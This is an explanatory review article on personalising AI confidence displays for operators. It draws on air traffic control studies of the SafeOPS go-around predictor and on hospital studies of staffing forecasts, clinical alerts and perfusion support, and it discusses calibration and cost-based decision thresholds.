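# Personalising AI explanations: why operators differ in whether and when they want a confidence value shown

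## What is a confidence value, and what would it mean to personalise it?

A confidence value is an AI tool's estimate, given as a number or grade, of how likely its output is to be right. Operators are the controllers, nurses, pilots and others who use that output at work and are responsible for the decisions they make with it. They disagree about whether they want to see a confidence value. Personalising the explanation means adapting what appears on the screen to the operator and the moment, so two people using the same tool may see different displays.

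SafeOPS, a European research project, built a tool that predicts go-arounds, in which an arriving aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. If another aircraft has just taken off ahead of it, the controller may have two aircraft climbing out close together. Suppose the tool predicts an 85% chance of a go-around while the arriving aircraft is still on its approach. The controller can hold the departing aircraft on the ground, but this wastes a slot if the other one lands after all. Should the radar screen show the 85%? Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, doubt that a busy controller could make quick sense of it, and ask what 80% would mean there compared with 85% or 99%. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's design guide for AI products, raises the same concern about a smaller difference: what should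 a user do at 85.8% that they would not do at 87%?

### Where the number comes from

The go-around tool is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "go-around" and "landing". It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a mathematical function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Neural networks usually use the softmax function, which exponentiates the raw score of each class and divides the result by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The final scores are positive and add up to one, so they obey the axioms of probability. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that this does not guarantee that events marked 85% happen 85% of the time. In its example, an image classifier gave scores that were too close to 0 and 1.

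Neural networks often err in that direction. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, explains part of the reason: during training, a network can overfit the measure that grades its probabilities, which makes them more extreme, without overfitting on its error rate. Engineers can correct much of this afterwards. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single constant, which engineers choose using data the network did not see in training.

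Another way to get a confidence value is to make the same prediction many times and see how much the answers vary. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) name the two usual techniques in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. An ensemble uses several separately trained models, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the prediction is uncertain. If the prediction is a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need on a given day, the spread of answers can give a prediction interval, a range within which the quantity should fall with a stated probability, often 95%.

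Chatbots can write a percentage next to the answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 to do this on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap was far wider on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, the models had an average confidence of 34.2% and a true chance of success of 9.6%. On easy question sets, most of the models were underconfident. Because the error varies with difficulty, an operator could not correct it by subtracting nine points from every figure.

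### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, outputs marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many past predictions, because in any single case the aircraft either goes around or lands. For example, three tools might each have issued 100 go-around warnings, 50 marked 90% and 50 marked 60%.

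| Tool | Go-arounds among the 50 marked 90% | Go-arounds among the 50 marked 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Overconfident | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Right only on average | 40 | 35 | 75 |

A controller who takes the overconfident tool's "90%" at face value expects 5 of those 50 aircraft to land, but 15 do. The error in the bottom row is harder to notice because average confidence is 75% and 75 aircraft do go around. Yet the 90% warnings come true 80% of the time and the 60% warnings 70% of the time. Researchers often summarise such gaps as an expected calibration error, the average distance between confidence and frequency, with each group weighted by its size. This error is 0 for the well-calibrated tool, 20 points for the overconfident one and 10 points for the one that is right only on average. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*,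 rank agreement of the averages as the weakest of four levels of calibration. They regard the strongest level, a correct risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics, as utopian.

A tool can be perfectly calibrated but useless. In the SafeOPS data, the base rate of go-arounds, meaning how often they happen overall, was 35 in every 10,000 approaches. A display showing "0.35%" beside every aircraft would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help a controller tell which aircraft were more likely to go around. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a weather forecaster who issues the long-run average every day. The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not. An operator checking a stream of outputs needs discrimination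 to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

The opposite failure does more harm, because the tool looks good on the usual tests. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every predicted risk of prostate cancer by 10. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy. Van Calster and colleagues describe a milder case in their comparison of two British models of heart risk. QRISK2-2011 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776 on a standard measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If doctors had treated everyone above a 20% risk, they would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men using QRISK2, which was well calibrated, and 206 using Framingham, which overestimated risk.

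Calibration can also worsen when a model is used in a new place or over a long period. A model developed at a hospital with many cases of a disease will tend to overstate the risk at a hospital with few, and patients and treatments change over the years even at the same hospital. Whoever shows operators a confidence value therefore has to keep checking its calibration.

### How high is high enough to act?

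Suppose the number is well calibrated and reads p. The operator can act (hold the departure, order the biopsy) or leave things alone. Acting on a false alarm costs C_false, missing a real event costs C_miss, and for simplicity correct decisions cost nothing. Over many cases with the same p, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper course when

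(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. This rule is old, and Flores and colleagues trace it in medicine to Pauker and Kassirer. They also give a fuller version that counts the value of correct decisions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the rule to allocate donor kidneys, with a threshold of two thirds where a miss is half as bad as a false alarm.

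If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. That doctor has a threshold of 10% and in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

If a false alarm is instead nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90%. A threshold that high may suit a control tower, because a miss by the tool leaves the controller where they are today, surprised by the go-around. A false prediction cuts the airport's capacity and adds to the controller's workload, according to the SafeOPS project's poster, *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool*. *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that controllers accept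 missed go-arounds as long as the predicted ones carry 90% confidence. The 9-to-1 ratio is an inference from that figure, and the controllers may have meant something looser, for instance that nine warnings in ten should prove true.

Suppose two operators use the same tool. Operator A assigns a loss of 9 units to a miss and 1 to a false alarm, and operator B does the reverse. The tool gives 100 cases a confidence of 30%, and 30 of them turn out to be real. If A acts on all 100, the 70 false alarms add up to a loss of 70 units; if A ignores them, the 30 misses add up to 270. For B, the loss is 630 from acting and 30 from ignoring them. A threshold alert, which appears only when confidence passes a set level and doesn't show the number, must be either on or off for all these cases. If the level is 50%, the alert stays off and A loses 270 units instead of 70. If it is 20%, the alert appears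 and B, if B obeys it, loses 630 instead of 30. Any fixed level will be wrong for at least one of them on some cases with confidence between 10% and 90%. If the screen shows "30%", A acts and B does not, and each is right given how they weigh the two errors.

This is the best argument for showing a number, though it has limits. An alert with a threshold that each operator can set would serve A and B just as well and give them less to read. Such an alert works less well when the importance of each kind of error varies from case to case. Vickers and colleagues describe doctors who would use a low threshold for a worried patient with school-age children and a higher one for an older man who dislikes invasive procedures, so a single setting for each doctor would be wrong for one of these patients. Some weightings are also unacceptable. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they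 think it unreasonable for anyone to demand a higher risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy.

Showing a confidence value also requires more of the model than a fixed alert does. Flores and colleagues point out that for an alert at 50%, the model only has to put each case on the correct side of 50%, even if its probabilities are otherwise badly wrong. If operators with thresholds anywhere from 10% to 90% are to use the value, it has to be accurate across that whole range. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) illustrates the effect of poor calibration with models that either act on an item or pass it to a person for review. It counts a wrong action as equivalent to ten reviews, which makes the ideal threshold for acting 90%. With that threshold, a well-calibrated model had an average loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to past data. A poorly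 calibrated model had a loss of 0.99, about the same as having a person review everything.

### What there is to personalise

The first decision is whether to show the value at all. Google PAIR advises designers to leave it off if it would not change what the user does, or if a misleadingly high figure might lead people to accept a result blindly. Such blind acceptance can cause over-reliance, which is following an AI output when it is wrong; the opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting an output when it is right. A good confidence value should reduce both by showing which outputs need checking, but a miscalibrated or misread one can make either worse.

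Timing matters as much in a control tower. A controller who gets a warning before clearing the departing aircraft for take-off still has every option, but half a minute later only the awkward ones may remain. In other settings there is time for progressive disclosure, which means showing a brief message first and further detail only when the user asks. Europe's aviation regulator uses the term "operational explainability" for the broader aim of giving the end user understandable, relevant information on an output at the right level of detail and the right time.

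The value can take many forms. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compared "The AI is 90% confident" with "the AI was correct in 180 out of 200 cases". The value can also be shown as high, medium or low, or as a change of colour. A forecast can include a shaded band. A diagnostic tool can list several candidate diagnoses, and with the technique that Penso calls conformal prediction, the list contains the true one with a probability fixed in advance. The simpler forms are quicker to read, but they depend on thresholds. If operators act on "high", then by the cost rule, whoever set the boundary between "medium" and "high" has also decided how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

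A manufacturer or employer can make these choices for everyone, or the display can be adaptable or adaptive. An adaptable display lets the operator change the settings, for example by switching off the percentage or moving the alert level. An adaptive display changes automatically based on information about the operator or the situation, for example by hiding the number when traffic is heavy. Adaptable displays require some effort from operators and depend on them knowing what helps them. With an adaptive display, operators may not know why the screen has changed.

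### Wanting a value and benefiting from it

The operators who ask for a confidence value are not necessarily the ones who decide better with it. They still have to look at the value and understand it before it can improve their decisions, and evidence about one of these steps is weak evidence about the next.

In a study by Zukerman and Maruf, 86 participants recruited online judged an AI's predictions of heart disease. They rated explanations with uncertainty information better in several respects than explanations without it, and the version with frequencies better than the one with only a percentage. The study measured how readily people accepted the predictions and what they thought of the explanations, but not whether anyone made fewer mistakes.

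Rollwagen and colleagues come closer to the other steps, with 16 ward managers and nurses who tried out a staffing forecast. When asked to pick the days on which the forecast of staff absences was least certain, participants who saw prediction intervals scored 0.31 on average, on a scale where 1 means naming all the right days and no others. The intervals lowered participants' confidence in their own decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Participants were about as successful at finding the days that needed a change of plan without intervals (0.96) as with them (0.94). That last result is weaker than it looks, because the screen highlighted those days separately and nobody had to read an interval to find them.

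The same study used eye tracking to compare where participants looked when scheduling advice came with written reasons and when it came without. Participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the advice when it included reasons, a median of 23.7% against 18.8%. They accepted about as many of the six suggestions either way, averaging 4.50 with reasons and 4.44 without. So people can look longer at an explanation and still decide much as before, and there is no obvious reason why a confidence percentage should be different.

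Operators' preferences still matter, because even a well-calibrated warning can't help an operator who has switched it off. Some of the controllers in Humm and Abate's workshops wanted to be able to switch off the go-around alerts if the predictions were poor.

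## What do air traffic controllers say they want?

The most direct answer comes from the SafeOPS workshops, where nine controllers looked at a go-around warning that included a percentage. Most of them concluded that they could do without the percentage, largely because of how a go-around unfolds and how little time it leaves.

### Why a go-around is hard on the controller

Go-arounds are rare. Pilots break off a landing because the approach has become unstable or something is blocking the runway. The manoeuvre is standard, but other traffic makes it difficult. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) describes airports where the go-around route runs close to the departure route. The crew has to fly the aircraft and set its course before talking to the tower, so the controller may hear about the go-around several tens of seconds after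 it began. By then another aircraft may have just taken off, with the one going around quickly catching up.

The controller needs the two aircraft to be 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart horizontally or 300 m apart in height. To achieve this, the controller may have to turn both away from their planned routes while telling neighbouring controllers what is happening. If the departing aircraft is the heavier one, its wake turbulence also endangers the aircraft behind.

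The SafeOPS model learned from recorded flight data and weather reports at two airports. It covers only the go-arounds that pilots decide on, because the data doesn't show when a controller is about to order one. At the time of the workshops, it made its prediction when an aircraft was 4 nautical miles from the runway. SafeOPS tuned the model so that about nine in ten of its warnings would be correct, even though it would then miss most go-arounds. The project's reason was that controllers prefer exact information to a probability they are not sure how to react to.

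### What the nine controllers saw

Humm and Abate report on eleven workshops held between July 2021 and February 2022, which took four hours of each controller's time. The tool could not yet run on live traffic, so the project team played animations of real flights on an imitation radar screen. Each arriving aircraft appeared as a yellow diamond with its callsign, altitude and speed beside it. When the tool predicted a go-around, the diamond and callsign changed colour, to red in the published pictures and apparently to magenta in the interviews. The display also showed the letters "GA" and put a percentage next to the callsign.

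Before asking about the screen, the researchers had the controllers go through their work step by step, first as they do it today and then as they would with the tool. For the second run-through, the controllers imagined one prediction close to 100% and another of 50% or less. In both cases, they would by default hold the departing aircraft until the arriving one had landed or gone around, because safety comes before capacity. In good weather, with two aircraft in the same wake category, a controller might clear the take-off anyway and watch closely, more readily if the predicted chance was low.

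Controllers who would hold a departure at 50% confidence as well as at 95% have a practical reason for not wanting to see the lower figures, though Humm and Abate do not make this connection. A display that includes the 50% cases will lead to more lost take-off slots and be wrong far more often.

### What they made of the percentage

Six of the nine controllers decided that a plain warning would distract them less than a number would. They wanted the warning to appear only above a threshold, typically 90% or higher. That threshold may be how sure they want the tool to be before it takes up their attention. They probably don't consider a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, because in the run-through they expected to act on a 50% prediction, which someone with that view would ignore.

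Two controllers understood what the percentage meant. Two said it was hard to understand and that working out what it implied would take too much of their attention. Four worried that someone might read it as part of the callsign. Callsigns mix letters and digits, so an "85" beside DLH94U could easily be misread this way. Those four suggested moving the figure to a new line, which would address their concern, but controllers would still have to interpret a number.

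One controller liked the idea of watching the confidence value rise or fall, because the change would be more informative than any fixed value. Humm and Abate take this minority view seriously because the figure has to be high for the prediction to be useful, so whether a go-around is becoming more or less likely may be more interesting. Controllers were generally against the idea because they expected to look at an aircraft's label for a few seconds at a time and would not try to remember the last percentage until the next glance. A small arrow might show the trend without anyone having to remember a figure.

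The controllers also wanted to know how far they could trust the number. They said their response to a prediction would depend on whether it was an accurate 80% or an inaccurate 100%. This is a matter of calibration, which cannot be judged from a percentage on the screen. Seven said the display's reliability would affect how often they used it. Seven also wanted an official document explaining what each state on the screen meant and what the system's limits were. Two wanted guidelines for handling predictions below 100%, though one controller warned that a document covering every situation would soon be too thick to use.

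The controllers' answers about change show that it is hard to decide when a warning without a number should disappear. Some controllers wanted the alert to stay as it was, whether or not the probability remained above the threshold. But they also wanted the screen to update instantly if the system recognised that the situation had changed. If the threshold is 90% and the estimate drops from 92% to 85%, the warning either disappears, and perhaps returns ten seconds later, or stays on even though the estimate is now too low to trigger it. A designer could set the level for switching off well below the level for switching on, which would stop the flicker but leave some outdated warnings on the screen. Humm and Abate recommend only that a warning should not come and go without some notice to the controller.

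### Extra detail and who wants it

All nine controllers agreed that contextual information, such as the weather or the stability of the approach, would be useful. Seven wanted it only on request, by clicking on the aircraft's label, and two preferred to avoid any additional text or figures. The controllers also disagreed about whether to show the cause of a predicted go-around. Two thought it was the only important thing missing from the screen, while four said they would not have time to read it.

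All nine controllers said their decision to click for the extra detail would depend on traffic and weather. With an aircraft still 8 to 10 nautical miles out and little else going on, a controller could use the detail to make a better plan. In heavy traffic, nobody would have time to look at it.

Four of the nine controllers added that the wish for detail depends on a controller's "management style". Some would want the main causes of the prediction, and others would care only about how the situation was developing. This is the workshops' best evidence for personalising the display, but it is fairly weak. The controllers were partly describing colleagues, and nobody measured these styles or checked whether controllers with different styles make different choices on the screen. The styles also concern the reasons for a prediction more than its probability. All nine controllers mentioned traffic,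 so these answers give more support for adapting the display to traffic than to personality.

### How early the warning has to come

All nine controllers said they wanted the prediction as early as possible. They generally check an aircraft's label on first contact, 8 to 10 nautical miles from the runway at the earliest, and a prediction would start to be useful then. The animations showed it at 4 nautical miles, which all nine said was close to the limit for changing a plan. At a typical approach speed of 135 knots, an aircraft at that distance reaches the runway in a little under two minutes.

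*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation that tests these answers. Between June and August 2022, five controllers directed one aircraft waiting to take off and another coming in to land, in weather too poor to rely on looking out of the window. The researchers scripted the warnings rather than generating them with the model. A predicted go-around appeared in red, with the aircraft's altitude and speed but no percentage. When an aircraft went around without warning, it came within 1.93 nautical miles of the departing one while their heights differed by less than 300 m.

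| Distance from the runway at the warning | What the controllers did | If the warning was right | If the warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles | Carried on as usual, since the departing aircraft already had its clearance | Little different from having no warning | Both aircraft kept their slots |
| 4 nautical miles | Held the departing aircraft on the runway and ordered the other to go around | Over 1,000 m in height between the aircraft whenever they were within 3 nautical miles of each other | An aircraft that would have landed had to make a second approach |
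| 6 nautical miles | Kept the departing aircraft off the runway and let the other continue | The same safe distance, but the departing aircraft missed its slot | The departing aircraft missed its slot |

The controllers in the workshops were right that a late warning is nearly worthless, but a warning at 4 nautical miles could still change what happened. If the controller responds by keeping an aircraft on the runway, the arriving one cannot land, and the controller has to order a go-around whether or not the pilots would have made one. The prediction then comes true either way, so the controller never finds out whether it was wrong. Anyone checking the tool's calibration from the airport's records would have to separate the go-arounds that pilots chose from those that controllers ordered.

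The simulation covers only poor visibility. Controllers told Beller and colleagues, for the 2022 evaluation, that visibility is this poor about 20 to 25% of the time at one of the two airports. In better weather, they would work much as they do today and treat the prediction as background information. The same controller could therefore reasonably want a prominent warning in fog and a discreet one when the weather is better.

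### Little appetite for settings

Humm and Abate asked controllers about configuring the display, and they list no controller who wanted more settings, though one might expect people with different management styles to want different settings. Four controllers said that configuring the display, like interacting with it in general, was unnecessary and distracting, but conceded that it might be useful to call up more information when there was time. A fifth objected that settings would mean more time looking down at the equipment. Humm and Abate nevertheless write that opinions differed on this point.

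This is a change from the start of the project, when, according to Beller and colleagues, controllers had agreed on requirements that included a display with customisable content and a minimum probability for showing a prediction. Perhaps customising appealed to them more before they had a screen to look at. They may also have meant different things by it. The controllers in the workshops already had slightly different settings on their own radar screens. Choosing a colour once, before a shift, takes no attention away from traffic, but adjusting a threshold with six aircraft on approach would.

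The controllers did want control in a broader sense. Some asked for an off switch, and all agreed that the system should take no action by itself.

### From the interviews to a design

Humm and Abate recommend leaving the percentage off the radar screen. They would mark only highly likely go-arounds, with a colour and a second cue, such as the letters "GA", in case a controller misreads the colour. Seven controllers accepted orange or magenta, two thought magenta might be too distracting, and two pointed out that another of their screens already uses magenta to mark an aircraft's first contact. The alert should also rank below more urgent ones, such as a warning that two aircraft are about to come too close together.

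Their case against the number draws only partly on the interviews. They also argue that people are bad at interpreting probabilities, and mention two known distortions. People sometimes treat probabilities as closer to 50% than they are, and sometimes as further from 50%, so that a medium to high probability becomes a high one. These distortions give some reason to expect misreadings, but because they run in opposite directions, a designer can't use them to predict which way a controller would go wrong, and the workshops did not measure either of them.

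Controllers wanted warnings that were both early and accurate, but Humm and Abate recommend giving up some earliness for accuracy. This is reasonable, given that the model caught fewer go-arounds the further out it had to predict. However, the simulation suggests that even an accurate warning can come too late to help, since one given at 2 nautical miles changed nothing.

The project's later summary, SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* (2023), repeats these points: only high-probability go-arounds, a longer look-ahead, and an optional display of causes. Controllers who want to know the cause can therefore see it without distracting the others. The same option could have worked for the percentage, which could stay hidden until someone clicks on the aircraft. This would have let the controller who wanted to follow the trend do so without much inconveniencing the six who preferred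 a plain warning.

### How much weight the answers can bear

The controllers in the workshops watched animations rather than handling traffic, so when they called the number distracting, they were predicting how it would affect them at work. They know their work well and their prediction deserves respect, but people can misjudge such effects in either direction. After a month of use, they might find the percentage easy to ignore, or even useful.

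The counts are also less reliable than they look. Humm and Abate held open conversations, so the questions and their order varied between controllers, and some questions were skipped when the conversation moved on. Six controllers preferred a plain warning, but the other three did not necessarily want the percentage. Some controllers changed their views on the percentage during the discussion, and it is hard to know whether they were thinking it through or moving towards what the researchers seemed to expect. At least two of the nine took part together, so their answers may not be independent.

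The study gives good grounds for leaving the percentage off a tower controller's screen by default. But it included nine people from two control towers, too few to estimate how many controllers would switch the figure on if they had the choice.

### Later studies of explanations

Two later groups of researchers asked controllers about a related subject, the reasons behind an AI tool's advice. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) from four countries, in video sessions of two to three and a half hours. They asked each officer to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system detects two aircraft on conflicting paths and proposes turning one and changing the other's altitude. The researchers then went through 11 purposes an explanation might serve, such as settling a doubt about a new system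 or writing a report afterwards.

All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the AI, and six wanted one when it treated two apparently similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven did not need an explanation, and the eighth wanted one available on demand. When they disagreed with the advice, four needed an explanation, and the rest did not or were undecided. One said an explanation could completely change a decision. Another said there was mostly no need for one after rejecting the advice.

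When the controllers ranked the purposes by importance, they put making sure that the advice was safe first. They put reports and supervisors last, even though these had produced the strongest demand for explanations. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with eight people. Still, controllers seem to want explanations most for work they can do once the traffic has gone.

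For live traffic, the controllers' suggestions resemble those from the SafeOPS workshops. One proposed a "Why?" button that would bring up a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft. Several wanted to be able to turn explanations on and off, and one said simple keywords would be enough. Another wanted any explanation to appear at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. Fennedy and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which controllers preferred a display with no explanation.

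None of this work tested a confidence value. Fennedy and colleagues mention the AI's confidence only in their discussion, as one of several factors that might determine how much a system does by itself. Their findings support brief displays with detail on request, but don't establish whether those displays should include a confidence percentage.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence. Controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, works out the best plans for all the relevant aircraft together. When controllers selected an aircraft, the screen marked the others that limited where that aircraft could safely go. With Falcon, the screen also showed the planned routes.

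The markings let controllers find mistakes. Hawk had flagged an aircraft as relevant because a faster one might catch up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference in speed negligible and judged Hawk too cautious. They saw the benefit of Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to follow, and one said "it is a lot to interpret". When an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft, they became steadily more negative about it. Controllers could still not trust an agent that was safe and easy to understand if it did not control traffic the way a good controller would.

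Procter and colleagues quote their controllers without saying how many held each view, and they call the findings preliminary. As in the SafeOPS workshops, more information on the screen was harder to use, and trust depended on how well the system performed. The agents displayed no confidence values, so here too the agreement is about explanations in general.

Carrying these findings over is also risky because the tasks differ. A controller can check Hawk's reasoning against the radar screen, which shows the speeds and distances involved. A go-around prediction at 8 nautical miles combines some 30 measurements, and the screen may not yet show anything unusual about the aircraft. The controller has to take the warning largely on trust, so a confidence value could be more useful there than beside advice the controller can verify in a few seconds.

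## What do hospital staff say they want?

Tower controllers objected to a percentage largely because they would have no time to read it. Hospital staff who plan shifts have far more time. One participant in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues said that drawing up a schedule takes a day to a day and a half. Even so, more than half of the comments on a forecast that showed its uncertainty were negative, which suggests that time is not the only problem.

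### A staffing forecast with time to study it

Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or their assistants, and the other four were nurses. The prototype forecast a ward's care needs and unplanned staff absences for the next 30 days, and everyone tried three versions. One showed the forecast as a single line, another added a lighter band around it for the 95% prediction interval, and the third also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants thought aloud as they worked. The researchers had set the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so participants were judging a way of showing uncertainty, not a working model's estimates.

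Rollwagen and colleagues asked participants to pick out the days on which the forecast was most or least certain. A wider band means a less certain forecast, so a forecast of 1 to 5 absences is less certain than one of 6 to 8. Participants often chose the day on which the band was highest, which in this example would be the more certain one. People made this mistake even after reading a note in the prototype that explained what the band's width meant.

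| Version | Confidence in own decisions (out of 7) | Finding the least certain days for absences (out of 1) | Finding the most certain days for care needs (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Line and interval | 3.94 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Line, interval and past performance | 4.44 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The comparison with past forecasts may have helped a little with absences, but everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain any improvement. One participant said they felt more confident by the third attempt. The partial recovery in confidence was also too small to rule out chance.

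The drop in confidence when the interval appeared is hard to interpret. Participants' confidence had no clear relation to how well they did on the tasks. Some may have become less sure because they realised the forecast could be wrong, which is what an interval is meant to show. But many people misread the bands, so some of the doubt probably came from confusion.

The researchers collected 44 remarks about the uncertainty display or the note explaining it. Five were positive, 23 negative and 16 neutral. Participants who made more remarks count for more in these totals. The researchers also had trouble agreeing on how to categorise the interviews, and settled their differences in a joint session. Even if a few disputed remarks were reclassified, negative remarks would still outnumber positive ones.

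### "What do I do with the uncertainty?"

One participant asked this, and it is a fair complaint. Suppose the forecast for a late shift is 3 absences, with an interval of 1 to 6, and the manager has to decide how many to cover. Covering one more wastes a nurse's shift if the absence doesn't happen and prevents a gap if it does. If a gap is four times as bad as a wasted shift, the manager should keep adding cover until there is an 80% chance that it will be enough, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The same weighing of the two errors sets the threshold for acting on a warning, but here it sets the number of absences to cover.

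A 95% interval doesn't show where that 80% point is, so even a manager who reads the interval correctly has to guess it. If absences are equally likely to fall above or below the interval, they have about a 97.5% chance of staying at or below its upper end. A manager who covers all 6 will usually have staff to spare, and one who covers only the 3 on the line will often be short.

An experienced planner said it was not much use to hear that the program was uncertain. The same planner, though, gave the study's clearest example of a use for the uncertainty display, which was to plan some spare staff for days when the absence forecast was very uncertain. Another participant expected to use the display often when starting out with the tool. Two people are too few to show that beginners want to see uncertainty and experts do not.

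Participants were much more positive about reasons. When the prototype suggested changes to the shift plan and added a short justification, such as "reduction of overstaffing", 32 remarks about explanations were positive and four negative. Nine participants also wanted reasons for the forecasts, for example why absences were expected to rise on a particular date. However, eye tracking showed that with reasons on the screen, the median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people who might otherwise have checked the plan.

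### Staff who had a use for it

Danish psychologists responded better to a display of uncertainty. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy service. The AI tool estimates which of four treatments suits an applicant (depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia). It makes each prediction 100 times, using Monte Carlo dropout, and shows the spread for each treatment as a violin plot, which is thickest where most of the results fall.

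The psychologists kept mixing up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", although the researchers had defined both, but they could describe what the plots meant. One looked at where the "big round shape" lay on the scale. This psychologist would probably trust the tool for screening when it was certain, and spend a little longer on the application when it was not. Another said that if the shapes overlapped too much, the team should review the case and the probability itself would hardly matter.

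These psychologists could already reread an uncertain case or ask a colleague about it. The plot also made the doubt easy to see, since an applicant who might have either depression or social phobia produces two overlapping shapes, whereas the ward planners had to compare widths along a moving line. However, Kelly and colleagues did not score the psychologists' readings as right or wrong, so some misreadings may not have come up in the interviews. The group was also fairly positive about AI from the start.

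A tool can go further and turn the uncertainty into an instruction. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses motion and door sensors in older people's homes to detect signs of infection, such as more trips to the bathroom at night. The tool calculates an interval for each day. If the interval lies wholly or almost wholly on one side of the halfway mark, the tool outputs "UTI" or "No UTI". Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", which means a nurse should look into the case.

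In a survey of 42 nurses, respondents judged the system's outputs valuable for clinical decisions. The three-way answer also helps nurses avoid misreading the interval, which is easy to do. The method places a day without infection at 0.25 and a day with one at 0.75, and guarantees that the interval will contain the correct point at least 90% of the time. An interval from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 60% to 90% risk of infection. A nurse who goes by the answer alone can't make that mistake, but has to accept the designers' choice of how much doubt is too much. The researchers had only 117 days of data from eight homes to build and test the tool.

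### Intensive care and heart surgery

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports what seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units said about a prototype that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient will deteriorate. Six of the 14 said such tools should show how certain a prediction is and whether it might be biased. One doctor wanted "shades of confidence", perhaps with intervals, rather than just a score. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. The counts include only people who raised a subject in an open conversation, so the eight who did not ask to see a level of certainty may not have opposed it.

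Six participants said the need for an explanation depends on how complex the patient or the decision is. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with telling pneumonia from another lung disease. Two participants said that junior staff need explanations more. Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference between junior and senior staff, but their evidence for it is thin. Only three of the 14 participants had less than ten years' experience, and the quoted remark about juniors comes from a senior nurse. As with the controllers' comments on management style, people were partly describing their colleagues.

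The prototype listed the main factors behind each warning, and the researchers showed participants cases in which two methods produced different lists for the same correct warning. This bothered participants surprisingly little. Six said, in effect, that they cared more about an accurate prediction than an accurate explanation, and 12 saw the explanations as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. If staff go to the bedside after every warning, a confidence value will matter mostly for deciding whom to see first. One senior doctor would trust a tool to help make that decision, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

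Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during heart surgery, have less time to think. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists, four of whom compared three ways of explaining a recommendation. A decision tree led through yes-or-no checks to the recommended action. A probability chart showed a likelihood for each possible action, to imitate a model's confidence. The third described how the case would have to differ for another action to be right.

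The perfusionists preferred the decision tree. One said it left room for "my own decision making as well". They could compare each step with what they knew about the patient, which they could not do with a figure of 70%. But experts on the research team had written the recommendations, and no working model produced the percentages. Nobody could therefore learn from experience whether "70%" was reliable, which is how users would normally find out whether a confidence value is useful. The perfusionists were also choosing between formats, so they might have accepted a percentage next to the tree.

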